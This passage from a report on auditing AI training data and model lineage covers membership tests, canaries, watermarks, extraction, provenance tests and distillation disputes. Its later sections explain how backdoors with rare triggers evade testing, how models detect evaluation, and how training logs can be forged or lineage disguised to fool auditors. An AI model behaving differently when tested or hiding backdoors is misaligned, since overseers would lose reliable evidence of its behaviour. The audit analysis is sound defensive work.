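Wang and colleagues removed the difference by using a model's training order. A developer shuffles the data before training, so the examples just before and just after a checkpoint come from the same distribution, but the checkpoint has trained only on the earlier ones. In this comparison, none of the six attacks they tried did significantly better than chance on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights.

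Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) got somewhat better results in *OLMo-Detect*, which matched the groups on text quality, date and vocabulary as far as the data allowed. The best of 18 attacks reached an average AUC of 0.68. Curated mathematics problems were much easier to detect than other data, and performance stopped improving between models with 13 billion and 32 billion weights. The scores were also fragile, since deliberately mismatching the groups moved the AUC by as much as 0.42. Banaei and colleagues point out that *OLMo-Detect* did not match texts on difficulty. When they did, tests without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance.

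Differences in topic also cause false positives. In the OLMo experiment, scientific papers that nobody had inserted became more probable by 0.042 per token, because the model had trained on other scientific papers. Inserting the paper itself had a smaller effect, 0.023. When Banaei and colleagues compared sets of 13 unused papers with unused Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training data in more than 99.9% of trials. The hospital could make the same mistake by comparing cardiology letters with radiology letters. If the vendor had trained on anybody's cardiology letters, all cardiology letters might look like training data.

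### The objection that nobody can measure the false positive rate

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*, argue that better matching will not solve the problem for commercial models. To convince a judge, a data owner has to show that the test result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the data. The relevant false positive rate for a text x is

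FPR = Pr[test flags x | model trained without x],

where the probability is over the random variation between training runs. Estimating it directly requires models trained in the same way without x. The owner does not know the rest of the training data or the exact procedure, and could rarely afford to repeat the training anyway.

Testing other unused texts does not establish the false positive rate for the disputed text. Suppose that half of all training runs without a disputed letter would by chance produce a model that gives the letter a high probability, while every other unused letter always gets a low one. A tester with one finished model would find no false positives among the other letters and report a rate of zero, even though the true rate for the disputed letter is 50%.

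Zhang and colleagues also reject the usual ways of choosing comparison texts. Texts written after the model's training cutoff differ in date from the texts being tested. Texts from just before and just after the cutoff are more alike, but they cover only a short period, the published cutoff may be wrong, and the developer may have collected the source of those texts years before it. The developer could not have obtained unpublished drafts, but drafts are usually less polished than final versions.

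Publishing a text also changes what other people write. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling picked Harry Potter's name at random from a list that also included "Leo Osborne". A model trained on no text from the books would still give the version with "Harry Potter" a higher probability than the version with "Leo Osborne", because reviews, fan sites and encyclopedia articles all mention Harry Potter. The comparison would suggest that the developer had trained on the books even though it had not.

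This argument is convincing when a tester can only query the model, but weaker when someone can repeat the training, as Banaei and colleagues did. At modest cost, the hospital's vendor could fine-tune its base model several times without a disputed letter, and an assessor could compare the results with the model in service. The evidence would then depend on the vendor's data and cooperation as well as on queries. A membership score that isn't proof can still be useful, for instance in deciding which records to ask for first.

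Zhang and colleagues accept three other methods: random canaries, watermarked data and long verbatim extraction.

### Random canaries

A canary is a random string that a data owner places in a document so that they can test for it later. Suppose the owner makes a list of 1,000 equally likely strings, draws one at random, hides it in a web page and keeps the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the owner calculates ℓ for all 1,000 strings and ranks them.

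If the developer did not train on the page, the model has no connection with the owner's draw. The published string is then equally likely to land in any of the 1,000 positions, so the chance that it ranks first is 1/1000. If it does rank first, that is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme when the data was not used. In general, for a list X and a rule that accuses the developer when the published string is among the top k,

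FPR ≤ k ÷ |X|.

This works without reference models because the randomness comes from the owner's draw. The odds are the same for any model independent of that draw, however unusual the model is.

A p-value of 1/1000 is the chance that the published string would rank first if the developer had not used the page. It does not mean there is a 99.9% chance that the developer used it. Suppose the string would rank first half the time if the developer had used the page, and the prior probability of use is 1%. After a positive result, the probability of use is 0.005 ÷ (0.005 + 0.00099), or about 83%, compared with 9% for the earlier test. Two independent canaries that both rank first would have a combined p-value of one in a million.

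The owner needs proof that they drew the string from the list before testing the model. Otherwise they could test the whole list, find the string that ranks highest and claim to have published that one. A dated copy of the page, together with a copy of the list held by someone independent, would help. The string should also be meaningless to readers, so that nobody discusses it elsewhere. If another website copies the page and its string, a positive result still shows that the string entered the training data, but not that the developer took it from the owner's site.

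The hospital could put canaries in the discharge protocols before sending them to the vendor, and other customers could do the same with their patient letters. However, data cleaning may remove strings that look like rubbish, and a vendor that expects canaries can search for them.

### Watermarked data

A text watermark is a statistical pattern in the choice of words. A secret key divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the text's owner uses a language model to write or rephrase the text with a slight preference for green ones. A model trained on enough of this text picks up some of the preference, which the owner can then look for in the model's replies.

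If half the vocabulary is green, 400 tokens of unrelated text should contain about 200 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √(400 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 10. A count of 250 is five standard deviations above the expected count. If the tokens are independent, the chance of a count at least that high is about 1 in 3.5 million.

Zhang and colleagues cite work that detected such a pattern with high confidence when as little as 5% of the training text was watermarked. A data owner could plausibly supply that much of a fine-tuning set, but few supply 5% of the text in a large pretraining run.

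*STAMP Your Content* (2025) describes a method that needs much less text. The owner makes several watermarked rephrasings of each document, publishes one and keeps the rest private. If the model consistently assigns higher probabilities to the published versions than to the private ones, the developer probably trained on them. The researchers tested this by inserting four sets of exam questions once each into 6.7 billion tokens of training data. The method detected all four, though each made up less than 0.001% of the total. It produced no false alarms on models that had not trained on the questions. Because the private versions have the same content as the published ones and come from the same process, the method avoids the problem with unfinished drafts. But it does not work for documents that the owner has already published in their original form, or for medical records whose exact wording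 matters.

### Long verbatim extraction

If a model reproduces a long, distinctive passage word for word, it is hard to explain unless some copy of the passage was in its training data. Zhang and colleagues give a rough bound on the chance of a false positive:

FPR ≲ |P| ÷ |U|,

where P is the set of prompts tried and U is the set of equally plausible continuations. Suppose a passage has 50 words, and the writer could have chosen between two equally good words at each point. There are then 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, possible passages. After a thousand different prompts, the chance of hitting the right one by luck is about one in a trillion. Real words are not equally likely, so the calculation is only a guide, but it explains why a long passage and a short prompt make better evidence.

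A model's ability to complete a predictable passage is weak evidence that it was trained on that passage. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) reports that models still completed some passages exactly after researchers had filtered them out of the training data, including a list of US presidents with their terms of office and a run of consecutive dates. Completing a standard warning about blood thinners would be equally weak evidence that the vendor had trained the model on a particular patient's letter.

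Extraction can sometimes recover most of a book. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the first Harry Potter book almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4% from GPT-4.1. All four were commercial models from 2025, and the researchers had to get round the safeguards of two of them to extract the text. These figures come from the most successful settings for a very famous book. The researchers tried 11 books still in copyright, and most attempts recovered no more than 10% of the text. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which covered 200 books and 14 downloadable models, likewise found that memorisation varied widely and that most models had memorised little of most books.

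Extracting a passage of a book from a model shows that the passage was in the training data, but not where the developer got it. The developer could have bought the book, downloaded a pirated copy or collected long quotations from websites.

### Testing a whole dataset

Dataset inference combines weak evidence from many documents. The tester calculates membership scores for a suspect set and for a held-out set of similar documents that the developer cannot have used, then tests whether the average scores differ by more than chance would explain. If they do not, the result is inconclusive.

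Combining documents helps because random variation averages out. If d is the average difference between matched pairs divided by the standard deviation of those differences, a tester needs about (2.49 ÷ d)² pairs to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level. In the experiment by Banaei and colleagues, d was 0.71, so 13 pairs were enough, even though the same scores identified fewer than 4% of individual documents. When they used the earlier checkpoint as the reference, d fell to about 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs.

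Averaging does not remove a systematic difference between the suspect set and the held-out set, so a larger sample only increases the statistical confidence in the wrong answer.

The method's defenders, including Pratyush Maini, who helped develop it, accept this problem and have tried to fix it. In *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025) collected 1,400 blog posts by one author, shuffled them and fine-tuned a model on some of them. The original test wrongly concluded that the model had also trained on posts left out of the fine-tuning, with p-values of 0.002 or less. It failed because even posts by the same person on related topics differed too much from one another.

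Their solution is to generate the held-out set. They cut the suspect documents into short passages and fine-tune a language model to continue some of them. For each remaining passage, they keep the opening and generate a new ending to compare with the real one. Since generated text still differs slightly from human text, they train two classifiers to tell the endings apart. One uses only the text, while the other also uses membership scores from the suspect model. If the second does significantly better, the extra information must come from the suspect model, which is evidence that it was trained on the documents.

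The method gave a p-value of 0.01 for the blog posts in the training data and 0.13 for the others. It also correctly classified used and unused text from all 16 subsets of the Pile, a public training collection. Four of the unused sets had p-values between 0.06 and 0.09, just above the 0.05 threshold. A court would probably want a stricter threshold, which some of the correct detections would fail to meet.

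This answers the complaint about mismatched comparison texts well, but it only partly answers Zhang and colleagues, because synthetic endings do not reproduce the effects of publication. If other websites quote a blogger's real sentences, a model trained on those websites may favour the real endings even if it never trained on the blog. The problem should be smaller for private patient letters, which other people are unlikely to have quoted.

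A data owner may also want to know how much of a collection the developer trained on. *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) estimates this fraction by comparing the collection with synthetic data that the model was not trained on. The average error was about 6 percentage points for one image generator, and the whole procedure took 42.5 minutes on one graphics processor. The paper tests only image generators.

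A related test checks whether an image classifier was trained on pictures from a particular image generator. In *Training Data Provenance Verification*, Xie, Song and colleagues (2025) train their own classifier on that generator's pictures and compare its accuracy with the suspect model's. They report that the test is over 99% accurate using only the labels that the suspect model returns. But they conclude that the suspect model was trained on the pictures unless it does significantly worse than their own. This wrongly puts the burden of proof on the developer, who could be innocent and still fail because the classifier happens to work well on those pictures.

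### When the provider withholds probabilities

Most of these tests need the probability that the model gives to text the tester chooses. Many providers return no probabilities, and those that do may return them only for text the model generates. Ahmed and colleagues had none for the four commercial models they tested. Extraction can work without probabilities, which is one reason it is attractive despite its low success rate. A watermark test that counts green tokens in the model's replies can also work without them.

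Researchers have developed versions of dataset inference that work from replies alone. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) fine-tunes the suspect model further and measures how much its continuations of the disputed text change, because continuations of training data change more than those of other text. The tester needs permission to fine-tune the model, as well as a comparison set that the developer definitely did not use. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) instead trains several reference models on the disputed data and checks whether the suspect's replies are closer to theirs than to those of copies not trained on that data. Both methods depend on suitable comparisons, so the objection about false positives still applies.

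The hospital can ask in its contract for access to probabilities, at least for the assessor. A provider may have good reasons to withhold them from the public, because they also help attackers find out whose records were in the training data.

### Why a negative result proves so little

The earlier test catches 10% of used letters and flags 1% of unused ones. If the vendor was equally likely to have used a letter or not, a positive result raises the probability that it did to 91%, while a negative result lowers it only to 0.90 ÷ (0.90 + 0.99), or about 48%. *Training Witnesses* (2026) states that statistical tests of training data can usually provide only positive evidence of inclusion.

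Failed extraction is weak evidence for the same reason. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 texts that LiRA ranked as most likely to be training data, of which 713 were. They could not realistically extract any of the 713, because even the easiest would have taken about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success. A missing canary is also weak evidence, since the developer may have removed the string and kept the rest of the page.

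A negative result is stronger evidence if the test can detect nearly all training documents of the same kind. The hospital's assessor could ask the vendor to fine-tune a copy of the model with some test letters included, then check how many of them the test catches. If it catches 95% of them with 1% false positives, a negative result for a similar letter would lower the probability that the vendor trained on it from 50% to about 5%. This is useful evidence that the letter was not used in the same way as the test letters, but it would not rule out that the vendor shortened or reworded the letter before training on it.

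Rewording also makes it harder to say what it means to exclude a text from training. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) points out that a paraphrased text may keep its sensitive information without matching the original, while a text that was never in the training data may overlap heavily with one that was. A vendor that trained on a summary of a patient's letter could truthfully say it had not used the letter, so the hospital should ask about copies, summaries and other versions as well as the original file.

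Neither positive nor negative results can show that a vendor's list of training data is complete, because testers can only try texts they know about. But a convincing positive result for a text missing from the list would show that the list is incomplete.

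## Can testing show which earlier model a model was built from?

Testing can often show that one model was built from another. This usually works better than testing whether a model was trained on a particular document, because a parent model influences nearly everything its descendants do, while a single document may leave almost no trace. The tests are much better at confirming a suspected parent than at finding one nobody suspected.

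### Why descent leaves traces

Training a model from scratch starts with random weights, so two separate runs end with different weights even if the models behave alike. Fine-tuning starts from the parent's finished weights and usually changes them only slightly. Even if the hospital's assistant has learned to write discharge letters, it will often choose the same next word as its base model when continuing a sentence about astronomy.

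A tester can therefore look for descent in a model's outputs or in its weights. Only the first option is open to the hospital.

### Comparing answers with a suspected parent

Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025), in *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, describe a test that needs nothing but queries. The tester sends the same unfinished sentences to both models and compares the first token of each reply. If there are T prompts, the agreement rate is

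μ = (prompts on which the first tokens match) ÷ T.

The sentences need several plausible continuations. Almost any model would complete "To be or not to" with "be", so a match there is worthless.

No fixed level of agreement proves descent. Among the small base models in the study, two sizes of OpenAI's GPT-2 agreed on 64% of prompts although neither came from the other, and the average for all pairs was 33%. The tester therefore also measures how often the suspect agrees with control models, which are similar models that are definitely not its ancestors. For each control i, a z-test checks whether the suspected parent's lead is larger than chance would explain:

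z = (μ − μᵢ) ÷ √(2m(1 − m) ÷ T),

where m is the average of the two rates. Suppose the hospital's assistant agrees with the named base model on 55% of 3,000 prompts and with the closest control on 40%. Then z is 0.15 ÷ 0.0129, or about 11.6, which chance cannot plausibly explain.

Each extra control adds another chance of a fluke, so the test applies the Holm-Bonferroni correction. With ten controls and an overall error rate of 5%, the smallest p-value must be at most 0.05 ÷ 10, the next at most 0.05 ÷ 9, and so on up to 0.05 for the largest. The test reports descent only if all ten p-values meet their thresholds.

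The researchers tried this on two collections of models from Hugging Face. One had 10 popular base models with 1 to 4 billion weights and 100 fine-tuned descendants. The other had 531 smaller models, including 57 base models, with 383 known parent-child pairs. With 3,000 prompts, precision (the share of reported parents that were correct) was 90% to 95%, and recall (the share of real pairs that the test found) was 80% to 90%. Precision rose to nearly 100% when the tester checked one suspected parent instead of searching the whole collection. But the false pairs in that experiment used randomly chosen wrong parents, and ruling those out is easier than telling apart two versions of a model from the same developer.

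Precision fell as the number of prompts rose, which is unusual for a statistical test. Suppose an unrelated model agrees with the assistant on 41% of prompts, and the closest control agrees with it on 40%. With 3,000 prompts, z is 0.8 and the difference is not significant. With 30,000, z is 2.5 and the test may wrongly identify the unrelated model as a parent. The difference is real in both cases, but similar training data could have caused it, and the p-value accounts only for chance in the choice of prompts.

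The choice of controls matters at least as much. With only four controls picked at random, precision dropped to 55% in the first collection and below 10% in the second, which included medical and coding models. The hospital's assessor should include other medical models as controls, because otherwise any medical model might appear related to the assistant.

### Using the order of the training data

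A second test, from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), avoids the problem of choosing controls. It relies on the fact that models remember recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. This leaves a faint record of the training order in the finished model, and models fine-tuned from it inherit that record.

The tester takes a sample of the parent's training examples and gets the log-probability ℓ that the suspect model gives each one, as in membership inference. The test statistic is the rank correlation between those values and the examples' positions t in the training order:

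ρ = corr(rank of ℓ(xᵢ), rank of tᵢ).

The random shuffle before training makes exact p-values possible. For example, a suspect model might rank a sample of ten examples in exactly their training order. Ten examples can be arranged in 10! = 3,628,800 ways, and the shuffle made each arrangement equally likely. If the suspect has no connection with that training run, the chance of a perfect match is about 1 in 3.6 million. As in a canary test, this holds for any suspect model, however its developer trained it.

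Real correlations are tiny, between about 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many examples. The z-score is roughly ρ√n, where ρ is the correlation and n is the number of examples. A correlation of 0.01 gives a z-score of only 1 with 10,000 examples but 10 with a million.

Kuditipudi and colleagues tested more than 40 descendants of Pythia and OLMo, two families of models with public training data. The p-value was at most about 10⁻⁸ in all but six cases. They also found an apparent mistake in the documentation of pythia-2.8b-deduped, a widely used model. It is supposed to have trained on a dataset with the duplicates removed, but its outputs matched the order of the original dataset, with a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰.

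Unlike a similarity score, the test also helps show which model came first. If the assistant reflects the base model developer's shuffle of the training data, it must have come after that shuffle. The remaining innocent explanation is that somebody trained a new model on the same data in the same published order.

The tester must have at least part of the parent's training data, in the order it was used. Many developers keep their data private for copyright or commercial reasons. Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that such a developer could disclose the order of one portion, such as the Wikipedia articles. An accuser also needs proof that they fixed the order before querying the suspect, such as a hash of the order published when training ended. The test also uses the suspect's token probabilities, although rough estimates from ordinary replies also gave low p-values.

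The hospital could ask the publisher of its base model to run the test. A publisher that wants to enforce its licence would have a reason to agree.

### Comparing the weights

An assessor who has both models' weights can compare them directly. Cisco released a free tool for this in April 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Cisco releases open-source toolkit for verifying AI model lineage* (2026), the tool examines architecture metadata, the tokenizer (the component that splits text into tokens) and the weights. Cisco's *Model Provenance Kit* describes a quick comparison of the architectures, followed by an analysis of the weights if the first step is inconclusive. The tool draws on the geometry of the embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model), the normalization layers (which rescale values between calculations) and a direct comparison of the weights.

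Particle.news' *Cisco Releases Open-Source Toolkit and Constitution to Verify AI Model Lineage* reports that Cisco measured its tool's accuracy at 96.4% on 111 pairs of models. That matches the four misses Cisco acknowledges, all after extreme changes to the architecture. The pairs may not be a random sample of the models people use, since a company testing its own tool chooses which pairs to include. Even if they were, four errors in 111 would be compatible with a true error rate of up to about 9%.

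*Models don't have passports* (Chang, Shah and colleagues, 2026), a later study by Cisco and the startup VAIL, shows how evidence from weights and from behaviour can differ. It examined Nemotron, a family of models from the chipmaker NVIDIA. Some Nemotron models started from the weights of Qwen, a family made by the Chinese company Alibaba, and others from Llama or NVIDIA's own weights. For each Nemotron model, the researchers found the most similar models in a catalogue and counted how many were Qwen models.

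| Documented starting weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by weights | Qwen share of nearest models, by behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 20.9% | 28.1% |
| NVIDIA's own | 11.9% | 20.4% |
| Llama | 0.0% | 3.9% |
| Share expected from the catalogue alone | 12.0% | 14.9% |

Both methods put the three groups in the right order. But the models built on NVIDIA's own weights behaved more like Qwen than expected, although their weights were not unusually similar to Qwen's. NVIDIA has used Qwen models to generate training data, which could explain the difference, though the two catalogues also contained different models. An assessor who relied on behaviour alone could mistake such a model for a descendant of Qwen. Chang and colleagues relied on NVIDIA's documentation to identify the starting weights. They treat similarity only as a reason to investigate or as support for other evidence.

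### How Composer 2's parent came to light

In March 2026, the company behind the coding tool Cursor launched a model called Composer 2. The launch materials presented it as a new Cursor model and did not mention a base model. According to Particle.news' *Cursor Confirms Composer 2 Built on Moonshot’s Kimi K2.5 After Community Discovery*, a developer who posts as Fynn then found that responses from Cursor's API contained an internal identifier referring to Kimi K2.5, a downloadable model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

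An identifier is weak evidence by itself, because it could be a leftover label or refer to another model that the same service uses. In this case, the companies' own statements settled the question. eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* reports that Cursor executives acknowledged the Kimi base, and that co-founder Aman Sanger called leaving it out of the launch post "a miss". Moonshot confirmed that Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial partnership through the hosting company Fireworks AI. Cursor later published its training recipe, and *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the next version, Composer 2.5, also started from Kimi's weights.

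The omission mattered partly because Kimi's licence requires products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the Kimi name prominently. A user quoted the licence in *Share your experience with Composer 2!*, a thread on Cursor's forum.

Outsiders would have had trouble proving the connection with the tests described above. They could not compare weights, because Cursor offered Composer through its own product, and the test based on training order would have needed Moonshot's data. They could have compared the models' answers, but heavy retraining can weaken the resemblance, and Cursor said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind the final model had gone into the Kimi base. The hospital's assessor should therefore look for stray model names in API responses, error messages and configuration files before paying for a statistical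 test, and ask the vendor to explain any that turn up.

### Distillation

Distillation means training a new model on another model's outputs. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones, but many forbid competitors from distilling their models. Definitions differ on whether a distilled model counts as a descendant. *Economies of Open Intelligence* excludes distilled models because they do not start from the earlier model's weights. Cisco's definition includes formal distillation but excludes merely training on text that another model wrote.

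In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models without permission. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (Anthropic, 2026) alleges that they used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including over 13 million by MiniMax, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 150,000 by DeepSeek.

The evidence came from Anthropic's account records. The company says it linked the accounts to the three developers through internet addresses, request metadata and shared infrastructure, and that some metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It also describes patterns unlikely to come from ordinary customers, such as coordinated timing and shared payment methods across accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of the traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

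If the attribution is right, these records are good evidence that the companies collected Claude's answers on a large scale. They cannot show which answers went into which model, because the training happened on the companies' own computers. Outsiders also have to trust Anthropic's account of the logs, and Anthropic used the allegations to argue for export controls on chips. CNN asked all three companies for comment, but *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) includes no reply from them. DeepSeek had not publicly answered similar allegations from OpenAI either.

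In July 2026, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. Business Today's *US claims China's Moonshot AI used Anthropic's Fable 5* reports that the Chinese embassy in Washington called the claims "entirely unfounded". *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that Moonshot employee Randy Xian replied that Fable had been public for only 15 days when K3 launched. Other critics complained that the US government had given no evidence.

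Xian's reply is a strong argument against Moonshot having trained all of K3 on Fable's answers, but a much weaker one against it having used them in a final round of fine-tuning, which can take only days. The gap may also have been longer than 15 days, because Anthropic announced Fable 5 for general use on 9 June.

The Insider's *Белый дом обвинил китайских создателей самой мощной открытой ИИ-модели Kimi K3* reports that Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tested K3's outputs and found that it identified itself as Claude in a significant share of its answers. This suggests that K3's training data included text written by Claude. But plenty of such text is on the public web, so Moonshot could have collected it without querying Claude.

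In September, Anthropic alleged that Moonshot had secretly forwarded some customers' requests to Claude and displayed the answers as Kimi's, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. If so, a tester who used Moonshot's own service and received a reply signed "Claude" might have been talking to Claude. Running Kimi's downloadable weights on the tester's own computer would rule this out, but it would not settle whether Kimi was distilled from Claude, because a student model doesn't inherit its teacher's weights.

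The largest allegation in that report, which concerned 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba, was again based mainly on account records. Exame's *Anthropic acusa modelos chineses de usar o Claude sem autorização* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the accounts shared one fixed prompt designed to extract Claude's reasoning. An investigator would need the accused company's training records to connect exchanges like these to a particular model.

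### Merged, retrained and disguised models

Some developers merge models by averaging their weights. The training-order test still worked on averages of several fine-tuned versions of one base model. A merger of two different base models is harder for the test by Nikolić and colleagues, because that test identifies a parent only when the merged model resembles it more than every other model on the list. If both parents are on the list and the merged model resembles them equally, the test identifies no parent.

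Heavy retraining gradually removes the resemblance, but traces of the training order can last a long time. Kuditipudi and colleagues detected the order of one OLMo model's first pass through its data after a further 2.3 trillion tokens of training (p < 0.0001), but they needed 256 million tokens of queries to do so. Retraining had also made the three Pythia descendants that came closest to escaping detection much worse at predicting ordinary text.

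That result is less reassuring about deliberate disguise than about accidental changes. A vendor that knows how the test works could train its model to vary its first tokens, and Nikolić and colleagues did not test their method against deliberate evasion. A vendor can also disguise a model's weights by reordering the network's internal units, which leaves its answers unchanged but would defeat a simple position-by-position comparison of weights.

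A different error can occur when the comparison set lacks the model's true parent. Cisco's tool came with fingerprints for about 150 base models, a tiny fraction of those on Hugging Face, so finding no match is weak evidence about a model's origin. A match can also mislead. Suppose the hospital's vendor started from a stranger's fine-tuned copy of the official base model, and that copy contained a backdoor. The assistant would still resemble the official model more than any control, so the test would support the vendor's fact sheet. The assessor should add the best-known derivatives of the base model to the comparison and ask the vendor for the hash of the exact file it downloaded.

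## Why can tests of a finished model not establish its whole training history?

Tests of a finished model cannot establish its whole training history for three reasons. A tester can try only a tiny share of the possible inputs, different training runs can lead to the same weights, and a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors designed to evade every available test. The first reason follows from the number of possible inputs. The other two rest on mathematical results, and researchers disagree about how much they matter in practice.

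### What a long run of clean tests shows

Suppose a model misbehaves on a fraction p of the inputs that a tester might draw. If the tester draws n of them independently at random, the chance that all n look clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate compatible with a clean run, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3 ÷ n.

After 100,000 trials without a failure, the hospital's assessor could say with 95% confidence that the assistant fails on at most about 3 inputs in 100,000. At 2,000 requests a day, that would be at most about one failure every 17 days.

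This is useful evidence of reliability, but only for inputs like those in the sample. Someone who plants a backdoor chooses a trigger that almost never comes up by chance, then supplies it on purpose. If the trigger is a sequence of three tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000, there are 100,000³ = 10¹⁵ possibilities. If each of the 100,000 trials contains one random three-token sequence, the chance that any of them contains the trigger is 10⁵ ÷ 10¹⁵, or one in ten billion. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 such sequences, but using prompts that long raises the chance to only about one in ten million. To have a 95% chance of finding the trigger, the tester would need about 3 × 10¹⁵ three-token trials, which would take 95,000 years at 1,000 a second.

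The 3 ÷ n bound is still correct in this example, because the backdoor responds to far fewer than 3 random inputs in 100,000. But the bound doesn't limit how often an attacker who knows the trigger can use the backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model. The bank checks the model on a sample of past applications and finds it accurate. The company could still sell applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change the last digits of the amount they request so that the model always approves the loan.

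Real backdoors often don't require the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that moving the trigger to another place in the prompt made little difference, and that words other than the planted one also set off the harmful behaviour. If a million different sequences worked as well as the original, a tester's chance of finding one of them in 100,000 short trials would rise, but only to 1 in 10,000.

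The bound also assumes that the tester recognises every failure, which is hard when the failure is a subtle flaw in code. It further assumes that the model behaves the same way in a test as in use, but models increasingly detect when they are being tested. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol: The System Card* (November 2026), reports more signs that the model detected that it was being evaluated.

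### How different data can produce the same model

Even a tester who could try every input would learn only how the model behaves. In *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue that the weights themselves do not identify the data that produced them.

Their argument starts from a single step of training. The training program takes a small batch of examples and changes the weights according to

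w′ = w − η × (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_b) ÷ b.

Here w and w′ are the weights before and after the step, b is the number of examples in the batch, and η sets the size of the step. Each g is the gradient for one example, which describes how the model's error on that example would change if the weights changed. The batch affects the step only through its average gradient, so in a model with a single weight, a batch with gradients of 2 and 4 has the same effect as a batch with gradients of 1 and 5.

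Thudi and colleagues call the deliberate use of this fact "forging". Suppose a patient asks a company to remove their record from a model. The honest way is to retrain without the record, which is expensive. A dishonest company could keep the model and edit the training log, replacing every batch that contained the record with one that has nearly the same average gradient. The log would then describe a plausible training run that never used the record and ended with the same weights.

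Large batches make this easier, because averages of many gradients tend to be close together. If σ² is the variance of the individual gradients, the average of b of them falls within a distance ε of the overall mean with probability at least

1 − σ² ÷ (bε²).

With σ² = 1, ε = 0.1 and b = 10,000, this is 99%. Two batches drawn separately from the same source will therefore both be within 0.1 of the mean, and so within 0.2 of each other, at least 98% of the time, even if they share no examples. Thudi and colleagues use this to prove that forging is possible at any tolerance above zero if the forger can choose the batch size and keep collecting data.

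They also tried it on a small network that recognises handwritten digits. For each training step that had used a chosen example, they drew many random batches without that example and kept the one whose result was closest to the original. With batches of 1,000 examples, the forged and original weights were about 10⁻⁶ apart.

*Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) applies forging to disputes over membership tests. If the hospital accused its vendor of training on a particular letter, the vendor could answer with a forged log in which the letter never appears.

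### Can an assessor catch a forged log?

An assessor who has the training log can repeat a step and compare the result with the recorded weights. Even honest logs rarely match exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) measured this error on four small models and compared it with the error that existing forging methods leave.

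When the forger replaced a whole batch, the forging error was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error in two common number formats, and 100 times in bfloat16, a less precise format. An assessor could easily notice a gap of either size.

Replacing one example in a batch is harder to detect because the other examples dilute its effect. With batches of 100 in bfloat16, the forging error was sometimes no larger than the honest error. Success varied widely during training, and a forger has to replace the example every time it appears. This need for repeated success protects an assessor less if the vendor made only one pass over its data, because a disputed letter would then appear only once.

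The assessor must also decide how much error to accept. In one experiment, repeating a step on the same type of chip with suitable settings gave no error, while repeating it on another type gave an error of about 10⁻⁶. An assessor who used the other type and allowed an error of only 10⁻⁸ would have rejected a genuine log.

*Unforgeability in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023), by Teodora Baluta and colleagues, sets out conditions under which no other set of examples could have produced a recorded training step. An assessor can check these conditions efficiently, and they held at every checkpoint the researchers sampled. But Baluta's group requires an exact match, which Suliman and colleagues consider unrealistic when the assessor lacks the original hardware and software.

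A forger could also invent examples instead of searching through real ones. Dixit, Hui and Saab (2025), in *The Measure of Deception*, prove that suitable inventions are extremely rare. Under fairly mild assumptions, the volume of possible examples that reproduce a given gradient to within ε shrinks in proportion to

ε^((d − r)/2),

where d is the number of values in an example and r is a smaller number that depends on the model. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and d − r = 10, this factor is 10⁻³⁰. Rarity does not stop a forger from constructing such an example deliberately. But Dixit and colleagues argue that the result would look unlike real data, so an assessor could find it with statistical tests on the logged batches.

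A forger who uses real examples usually leaves too large an error, while invented examples may look abnormal. Replacing a whole training set seems impractical with the methods published so far, but hiding one letter in a large batch remains plausible.

All these checks require the training log, so the evidence that forging is difficult gives the hospital no protection by itself.

Forging does much less to weaken positive evidence that particular data was used in training, because it shows that another history is possible but not that it is likely. For example, a forged log does not change the probability that a canary test would give a positive result by chance.

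### Backdoors that queries cannot find

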